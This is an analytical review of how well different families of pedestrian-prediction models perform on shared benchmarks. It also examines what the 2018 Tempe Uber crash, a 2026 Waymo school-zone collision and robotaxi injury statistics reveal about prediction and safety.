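Published scores rarely show which family of pedestrian models predicts best, because most research groups use their own recordings, inputs and measures. A few studies have compared several kinds of model on the same data. Some cover people walking without cars nearby, or drivers meeting other drivers, so their results apply only indirectly to crossings.

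### Constant velocity against neural networks

Most comparisons of predicted paths use two measures. The average displacement error, which researchers also use to calibrate social force models, is the mean distance between the predicted and real positions over all the predicted moments. The final displacement error is the distance at the last moment. Suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian will walk into the road at 1.35 metres per second, but she waits at the kerb. After 4.8 seconds, the final displacement error is 6.5 metres. If the model predicts 12 positions, 0.4 seconds apart, the average displacement error is 3.5 metres.

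*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) used these measures to compare neural networks with a simple rule. The rule, called the constant velocity model, assumes that people keep the speed and direction they had between their last two recorded positions. The recordings show 1,950 pedestrians in five places, such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each model received 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The networks trained on recordings from four places and predicted paths in the fifth. They included RED and SR-LSTM, two of the leading networks at the time.

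| Model | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.83 m |
| RED | 0.44 m | 0.91 m |
| SR-LSTM | 0.45 m | 0.94 m |
| Linear regression | 0.48 m | 0.97 m |
| Simple neural network | 0.74 m | 1.48 m |
| Constant acceleration | 0.84 m | 2.11 m |

Other networks generate many possible paths, and researchers usually score only the best of 20. To compete with these, Schöller and colleagues rotated the constant velocity prediction by random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Its average error fell to 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for the network Social GAN, although Social GAN was better in three of the five places. This way of scoring is of little use for a vehicle, which can't know which of the 20 paths will be right.

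The networks did poorly partly because they had learned walking patterns specific to particular places. Outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the main direction in the other recordings. The simple network's average error there was 1.59 metres, compared with 0.27 metres for the constant velocity model. Schöller and colleagues also found that the networks barely used a pedestrian's older positions, and that adding the past movements of nearby pedestrians made predictions worse.

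The result probably reflects the recordings as much as the networks. Most people in the recordings were walking steadily, whereas crossing decisions involve starting and stopping. The constant velocity model always predicts that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will stay there.

In later work, how well the constant-velocity model compares with others depends on the measure. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) tested how often a model's predictions included the place where a pedestrian would end up. The paper's own model succeeded 95% of the time and constant velocity 39%, though this test favours models that can list several destinations. Yang and colleagues rejected constant velocity for shared spaces despite its low average error, because it let pedestrians walk through the car. Researchers still use it where people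 mostly walk straight, for example in the robot planner of *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026).

### Social force models against Social-LSTM

In *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods*, Korbmacher and Tordeux (2021) collected six studies that tested both a social force model and Social-LSTM, a neural network that predicts each pedestrian's path using information about their neighbours. The network had the lower average displacement error in five of them. The social force model's error ranged from 0.55 to 4.4 times the network's, with a median of about 1.6. Korbmacher and Tordeux conclude that social force and similar models are now a questionable choice for predicting individual paths over a few seconds.

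The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Nine studies tested Social-LSTM on the same recordings, with the same measures and prediction length, and reported average errors from 0.08 to 0.72 metres. One reported a final error smaller than its average error, although errors normally grow with time. In the study that introduced Social-LSTM, the two models' average errors differed by only 0.12 metres and their final errors were almost equal. The choice of model therefore seems to matter less than how a research group implements and tests it.

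Some of the social force models may also have been badly set up. In the study with the largest difference, the social force model's average error was 4.28 metres. If the model predicted the usual 4.8 seconds ahead, assuming that everyone stands still would have produced an average error of about 3.5 metres for pedestrians walking at normal speed.

Korbmacher and Tordeux consider the two approaches suited to different uses. Social force models can simulate large crowds, and a user can adapt them by changing a parameter, for example when people keep more distance during a pandemic. A network needs new recordings to learn such a change.

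### Learned models and the simulator trials

*Cross or Wait?* (Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) used data from the linked-simulator study *Who goes first?*, on which a logit model had already beaten two Nash games. It compared logistic regression, which is the logit model used as a classifier, with a neural network and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Each model predicted whether the pedestrian crossed first from TTA, waiting time, crossing type, and both people's ages, genders and scores on two personality questionnaires.

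| Inputs | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.9% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| No personality scores | 85.8% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| TTA, waiting time and crossing type only | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that personality affects crossing decisions in ways that logistic regression can't capture. A simpler explanation is that a flexible model could identify each pair of participants and learn that pair's habits. The researchers divided the trials at random, so each pair's 40 trials were almost certainly split between the training and test data, and two people's ages, genders and questionnaire scores together probably identify the pair. Testing the models on pairs absent from the training data would distinguish between these explanations.

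An autonomous vehicle would not have access to a pedestrian's questionnaire scores. When the models used only the three inputs a vehicle could plausibly estimate, they were equally accurate. They were also about equally accurate at predicting when a pedestrian would start crossing, with average errors of 0.66 seconds for the random forest and 0.68 seconds for linear regression. Adding personal information reduced the random forest's error to 0.43 seconds.

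The network with all inputs outperformed logistic regression only at unmarked crossings, where it was right in 89% of trials, compared with 80% for logistic regression. At the zebra crossing, every model reached about 91%. The published scores imply that pedestrians went first in roughly 88% or more of the zebra-crossing trials, so always predicting "cross" would have been about as accurate there.

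### Testing on unusual decisions

The choice of test cases can change which model performs best. Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, compared six models on drivers who were changing lanes, entering roundabouts or turning left. No pedestrians took part, but the drivers faced a similar choice between going in front of an approaching car and waiting for it to pass.

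The researchers trained each model on 80% of the cases and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the test cases either at random or by taking the least intuitive decisions, in which drivers had accepted the smallest gaps or refused the largest. Four of the models predicted only whether the driver would go. Among these, logistic regression had the best AUC in all 16 comparisons with random test cases, but in only 2 of 16 with the least intuitive ones. The other models generally performed worse on the least intuitive cases too.

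The second test is harder than real life because it removes the most unusual decisions from the training data. But these are the decisions a planner most needs to be warned about. Misjudging someone who steps out into a 2-second gap is far more dangerous than misjudging someone who waits for a car that is about to pass.

Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov also measured how much needless braking each model could prevent. They took its predictions at the last moment when the car could still brake safely, and lowered the threshold for predicting that a driver would go until the model caught every driver who went. Then they counted how many of the drivers who waited were still classified correctly. One bad prediction can ruin this score. If the model gives a 2% chance of going to a driver who then pulls out, the car has to brake for every driver with a chance of 2% or more.

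On unusual test cases, no model did much better than random guessing by this measure. The estimates are rough because the roundabout recordings contained only 33 gaps that drivers accepted so late. Still, the result suggests that a good average score does not justify letting a car rely on a model in an emergency.

### How a low average error can mislead

Suppose 95 out of 100 pedestrians walk along the pavement and five step into the road. One model has an error of 0.3 metres for the 95 and 4 metres for the five, so its average error is 0.49 metres. Another has an error of 0.5 metres for everyone. The first model has the lower average, but its error is eight times as large as the second's for the five pedestrians the car might hit.

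Displacement errors also don't measure direction. Predicting a pedestrian's position 1 metre too far along the pavement hardly changes the car's plan, but the same error across the kerb can put her in the car's path or remove her from it.

Training a model to minimise mean squared error can make the problem worse. Suppose a pedestrian has a 30% chance of walking 6 metres across the road and a 70% chance of staying at the kerb. The single prediction with the lowest expected error is 1.8 metres into the road, where she is unlikely to end up.

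Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, checked whether accurate models also behave like people. They trained three models on recordings of two American motorways. The models' root mean square errors for predictions five seconds ahead were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres. All three reproduced almost perfectly which car reached a merging point first. One of them predicted each car without considering the others, so a model can get the outcome of an interaction right without representing the interaction.

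The models did much worse on courtesy lane changes, in which a driver moves over to make room for a merging car. The model with the lowest error predicted the fewest of these. Srinivasan and colleagues counted every lane change near a merge, so some drivers may have moved over for other reasons. Only one of ten comparisons showed significantly more lane changes when two cars were due to arrive together. But the model with the lowest error predicted too few lane changes, whatever the drivers' reasons.

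A comparable test for pedestrian models would check whether simulated pedestrians hesitate, turn back or cross early in front of a yielding car as often as real ones do. Wang, Ebel and colleagues took a step in this direction by testing for ten crossing phenomena, but they mostly checked whether a pattern appeared, not how often.

### What replayed recordings cannot show

A recording contains only one vehicle action for each encounter. Suppose the recorded car braked and the pedestrian crossed. If the planner under test holds its speed instead, the replayed pedestrian walks in front of it, although the real one might have waited. If the recorded car held its speed and the pedestrian waited, a planner that brakes will wait for a pedestrian who never moves. Replay therefore favours planners that copy the recorded driver.

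Even a large collection of recordings may contain few cases in which drivers kept their speed towards someone who was clearly about to step out, because drivers choose when to brake partly by watching the pedestrian. *Explaining human interactions on the road* criticises most research on predicting intentions for assuming that a vehicle can passively estimate what other road users will do, when the vehicle's own behaviour also influences them.

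Another option is to generate the pedestrian's response with a statistical model, as Chen and colleagues did using a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to their recorded crossings. The model can generate responses to vehicle approaches that were not recorded, but these responses are only as accurate as the model.

### Evidence accumulation

Between the hand-written rules and the large networks are models from psychology, which have few parameters but describe how a decision develops over time. In an evidence accumulation model, the evidence D for crossing changes as follows until it reaches a boundary and the pedestrian sets off:

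dD = m dt + σ dW,

where m, the drift, is the strength of the evidence at that moment and σ dW is random noise.

Suppose the drift is 0.5 × (TTA − 4) per second, the boundary is 1, and there is no noise. If a car approaches at constant speed from a TTA of 7 seconds, the pedestrian sets off after about 0.8 seconds. If the TTA starts at 5 seconds, the evidence rises to 0.25 in the first second and then falls, so she waits.

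Suppose a car 30 metres away brakes from 10 metres per second at 2.5 m/s². Its time to arrival (TTA) starts at 3 seconds, so the evidence falls at first. As the car slows further, its TTA grows quickly and the evidence recovers. The pedestrian sets off after about 3.9 seconds, just before the car stops. Unlike a single logit curve, the model can therefore produce both the early and late crossings that people make in front of yielding cars.

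*Knowing When to Move* reviews 28 publications on evidence accumulation models in traffic, six of them on pedestrian crossing. Several comparisons suggest that these models explain the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or threshold does. Brain recordings also provide some support. In work by Ma and colleagues, the recordings fitted a drift (the average rate of accumulation) based on the expected benefit of crossing better than one based only on time to arrival (TTA).

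Accumulation models do not consistently outperform other kinds of model. A 2025 comparison by Tian and colleagues included an accumulation model, a choice model with a perceptual threshold, and a neural network. The accumulation model matched pedestrians' behaviour in fewer conditions than the choice model. It was at a disadvantage because it kept parameters from earlier data, but a vehicle in a new city would also have to start with old parameters.

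Most of the reviewed studies never tested their models on new data. Most of those that estimated parameters pooled all participants, which can hide large differences between people, as with the logit model. The review shares authors with 23 of the 28 publications, so comparisons by other groups would be valuable.

### How much psychology a model needs

In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula and colleagues made accumulation one part of a larger model of drivers and pedestrians. Instead of fitting recorded paths, they started from five behaviours that researchers had observed in traffic:

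- Drivers speed up to go first.
- Yielding drivers brake harder than necessary and stop well short of the crossing.
- Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car.
- They also slow down before crossing in front of a car that keeps its speed.
- They set off before a yielding car has stopped.

The simplest version valued each action by its consequences half a second later. It reproduced only two behaviours, the pedestrian's hesitation in front of a yielding car and her early start. When each side could reason about the other's intentions, the pedestrian in some versions hesitated in front of a car that kept its speed, but no driver sped up to go first or stopped short.

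The two driver behaviours appeared once the model also used a longer time horizon. A driver who brakes harder than necessary loses time at first, but may regain it if the pedestrian crosses sooner. A half-second horizon is too short to include this benefit.

The model also needed noisy perception to produce all five behaviours together. Overestimating a vehicle's time to arrival (TTA) is much more dangerous for a pedestrian than underestimating it, so uncertainty makes her slow down.

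A behaviour counted as reproduced if the model could produce it with some plausible parameter values, so these tests do not show how often it would occur. The researchers then compared the models with 7,200 crossing trials by 60 people in virtual reality. Only versions that combined accumulation with a Kalman filter produced both early and late crossings. The researchers also used the final model, without fitting it to the outcomes, to predict who went first in 32 driver-pedestrian pairs, apparently those in Zhang and colleagues' data. It captured the effects of TTA and zebra markings well.

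This is good evidence that simple payoffs leave out something important. But it does not directly test the one-shot games that Kalantari and colleagues fitted, because the simplest version repeats its short-sighted choice throughout the encounter. The full model also has faults. With some parameter values, its road users stop and never start again, and its drivers speed up to go first less than real drivers do.

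Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, used the psychological model to make predictions and tested it on encounters between cars. They compared it with logistic regression and Trajectron++, a general neural network for predicting paths. The psychological model can use only the positions and speeds of two road users, so they gave the other two models roughly the same information.

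On randomly selected roundabout cases, the psychological model's average displacement error was 1.08 metres, compared with 1.33 for logistic regression and 1.43 for Trajectron++. This result depended partly on Trajectron++, because the psychological model predicted only whether and when a driver would go, and versions of Trajectron++ supplied the path. On the other measures, with unusual decisions held out for testing, the psychological model did better than logistic regression in six of eight comparisons and worse in none. Compared with Trajectron++, it did better in none and worse in two.

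Surprisingly, a version in which the other car kept its speed predicted about as well as one in which both drivers reacted, and slightly better on unusual decisions. This resembles the motorway result, where a model that left out other cars still predicted who merged first. A forecast can leave out how drivers affect each other if the recorded cars mostly behave as expected, but a planner needs to include it when choosing whether to brake.

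### Hybrid models

A hybrid model puts a neural network inside a rule-based model or uses one to train the other. Korbmacher and Tordeux consider hybrid models promising because each approach is strong where the other is weak, but they base this view on a few early studies.

In a social force model, for example, the designer can keep the term that drives a pedestrian towards her destination and let a network calculate the force from the car:

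dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + network(position and speed of the car relative to her).

The network could learn that a car that has stopped to yield should exert little force, a case the usual distance formula gets wrong. Alternatively, the designer can keep that formula and use the network only to set its strength and range. This makes the model less flexible but guarantees that the force weakens with distance.

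Even with the equation, the network may learn from misleading data that a slowing car pulls pedestrians into the road, just as a classifier that relies on the car's speed might.

Another kind of hybrid uses a rule-based simulation to generate training data for a network. The simulation can supply thousands of rare encounters, but the network will also learn any unrealistic behaviour in it.

### The five families side by side

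No published comparison covers all five families on the same crossings, so the table combines results from different tests.

| Family | Input | Output | Data needed | Mutual influence | Typical failure | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | Positions, velocities, destination | Path and speed | Tracked paths to fit a few parameters | Both sides react, but neither anticipates the other's choice | Cannot wait or negotiate without added rules | Simulating movement in shared spaces |
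| Cellular automata | Occupied cells, speeds, rules of priority | Moves between cells, delays, traffic flow | Traffic counts, walking speeds, yielding rates | Only through fixed rules | Individual encounters are too coarse | Comparing road layouts and traffic levels |
| Games | Arrival times, priority, payoffs | Probability of going first | Encounters with both sides recorded | Yes, through what each side expects | Several equilibria, and payoffs that transfer poorly | Explaining who goes first in controlled encounters |
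| Classifiers | Video, or measured distances and speeds | Probability of crossing | Many labelled recordings | Usually not | Treats the driver's reaction as a cause of crossing | Warnings 1 to 2 seconds ahead in familiar settings |
| Reinforcement learning | Noisy observations, reward, human limits | Step-by-step actions | Many simulated trials, and human data to check them | Yes, if both sides react during training | Depends on the chosen reward and simulator | Reactive pedestrians for stress tests in simulators |

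## What crashes and road records show

On a real street, a pedestrian model works alongside sensors, a planner, brakes and sometimes a human supervisor. Crash investigators can trace how a wrong forecast leads to a collision, and fleet records show how often people are hurt.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV testing an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. A human operator was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

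Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of that label, such as continuing along its lane, and combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

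| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
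| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every forecast by the software placed the pedestrian outside the car's path. The software then planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer steer around her.

The software was built on the mistaken assumption that an object's label determines where it is going. It gave pedestrians no crossing goal away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks during tests. Even the correct label might therefore not have been enough to predict that she would cross. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her velocity, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

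The pedestrian was already crossing when the car first detected her, so predicting her path did not require a model of gap acceptance or negotiation. She was then about 3 metres from the central kerb, and she walked roughly 9 metres further, at an average of about 1.6 metres per second, before the car hit her. If she walked steadily, the constant velocity model that Schöller and colleagues tested would have predicted several seconds before the crash that she would be in the car's path.

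A more elaborate model could have done worse. The car's video shows the pedestrian only for the last two seconds, and she looks towards the car about one second before impact. If she had not noticed the car earlier, a game model that assumed she had could have wrongly predicted that she would stop.

A correct forecast would have left enough time to brake. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second (45 mph). Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was more than 42 metres from the point of impact until 2.1 seconds before the crash.

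When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The software was also designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe, so it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph.

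The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber's poor safety culture also contributed. Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency brake to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this brake prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results support having a safety layer that doesn't depend on the main pedestrian model.

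Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several parts of the system and knew which crash it had to avoid, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other crossings.

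### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car in the queue, on the side away from the Waymo car, and crossed quickly between that car and the SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15-mph zone.

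Official accounts differ on some details. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's later account, which draws on video, describes a queue instead. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the police mentioned no injuries, but the NTSB says the girl reported minor ones and did not need an ambulance.

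In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo says that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver, as modelled by Waymo, would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not published an impact speed. The comparison is physically plausible, because if both braked at 7 m/s², the human would only have to start braking 0.3 seconds later than the car. But it appears to assume that the human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school, and NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution.

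A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping from 15.9 mph. If Waymo's figure is right, a car travelling at 15 mph and braking equally hard would have stopped before reaching the girl, had she appeared at the same distance ahead. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds only half a second over 30 metres, roughly the length of the queue.

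No pedestrian model could have predicted the girl's path from her movement while the other vehicles hid her. A model could still have estimated how likely a child was to emerge from between cars near a school at that hour, and the planner could have used this estimate to choose a lower speed. To guarantee that it never hit a running child, the car would have to drive much more slowly, closer to the 7 km/h (4 mph) limit calculated earlier for a possible sprint.

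### Pedestrian injuries per mile

The latest published comparison of robotaxi and human pedestrian-injury rates comes from Waymo itself. It covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 87 crashes, which implies about 7 crashes instead of 94. An exact Poisson calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 97% for the reduction. The interval accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

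According to an earlier edition, Waymo had 6 pedestrian injury crashes in 220.6 million miles through March 2026, compared with an expected 81. That is one every 37 million miles instead of one every 2.7 million. The method comes partly from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study that found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. Waymo puts that reduction at 92%.

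Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the areas where it operates, weighted towards the places where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Without this correction, the number of pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 81 to about 55, but Waymo's cars would still have 89% fewer. The human mileage data do not distinguish between times of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison can show an improvement over current traffic but not over a consistently careful driver.

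The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, independently studied crashes of all kinds. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The table compares the study's reductions by city, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), with Waymo's own figures for injury crashes through March 2026.

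| City | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes | Waymo: crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 72% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 62% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |

San Francisco has the smallest reduction in one analysis and the largest in the other. Both results can be right because the two studies count different crashes over different periods. The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the kind of crash and the human benchmark. The IIHS figures support the claim that Waymo crashes less often overall, but they do not independently confirm the 93% reduction for pedestrians.

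### Why a fleet record cannot identify the best pedestrian model

A low injury rate reflects the whole vehicle and how the company operates it. Waymo's cars sense in all directions, can react quickly and are never impaired by alcohol. The rate also depends on their speed, their routes and any change in how pedestrians behave around cautious vehicles. A slow car with excellent sensors and a simple pedestrian model could therefore cause fewer injuries than a faster car with a better model.

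Emergency braking alone probably doesn't explain all of Waymo's 93% reduction. Vinkestijn and You cite a study of real crashes in which automatic emergency braking reduced pedestrian crashes by only 27%. But those cars had human drivers, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much pedestrian prediction contributes.

Suppose a company compares injury rates before and after changing its pedestrian model. If vehicles using the old model have one pedestrian injury crash every 37 million miles and the new model halves that rate, the company would need about 1.7 billion miles with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would also have to keep the sensors, speeds and routes comparable throughout.

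A system with a good record can still have a serious flaw. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. A company could compare two models faster by counting events that are more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking or narrow misses, especially if it tested both models in the same conditions.

Outsiders can learn little about the models from public crash data. US companies must report crashes, even minor collisions, under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used these reports to study injuries, vehicle movements and crash types, but none of the fields in the paper's accuracy checks records what the car predicted a pedestrian would do. The reports also include descriptions written by the companies. In 46% of cases where another field named a police agency, the description did not mention police involvement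 and Jang's program classed the crash as not reportable to the police.

Waymo discloses more about outcomes than most operators. It publishes its mileage, crash counts by type and the identification numbers of the crash reports it uses, so other researchers can check its calculations. Only a few operators publish the mileage needed to compare crash rates. But researchers can't tell from these data how a car predicts pedestrian behaviour. The initial federal documents on the Santa Monica collision identify the software only as Waymo's fifth-generation driving system.

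The Tempe report is much more informative because Uber gave investigators detailed data and explained how the software assigned labels and goals. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate them. Even a detailed assessment would not let outsiders compare pedestrian models unless it included the models' forecasts and what the pedestrians actually did.

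### Crashes from behind

A car that brakes for a pedestrian can be hit from behind if the following driver reacts too late. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, and the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 7 m/s². The following driver needs a gap of 15 metres if the front car also brakes at 7 m/s², but only about 4 metres if it brakes at a comfortable 2.5 m/s². Forecasting a crossing earlier could therefore also protect people in the car behind by allowing gentler braking, though most published crossing classifiers predict only one to two seconds ahead.

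Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind.

Jang found a similar pattern in driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. A low ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely run into others, that others often run into them, or both.

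Waymo's figures suggest that the first explanation matters more. Its cars had 73 front-to-rear crashes with injuries through March 2026, compared with 139 expected for human drivers. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind in about 65 of the 73. Human drivers would be hit from behind in about 70 of the 139. By this rough estimate, Waymo cars are hit from behind in injury crashes about as often as human-driven cars.

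But counting injuries may understate the number of collisions. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's crash data had no passengers, so nobody inside them could be injured. Other drivers could therefore hit robotaxis more often than they hit human-driven cars without causing more injuries.

Neither set of figures shows how many of these crashes happened because the car was yielding to a pedestrian. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones, and saw no sign that the driverless cars' driving style makes such crashes more likely. But a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the car behind hits it, so these percentages do not rule out abrupt braking as a cause. To measure the downsides of yielding, researchers would need to know why each car was braking and whether the pedestrian crossed.
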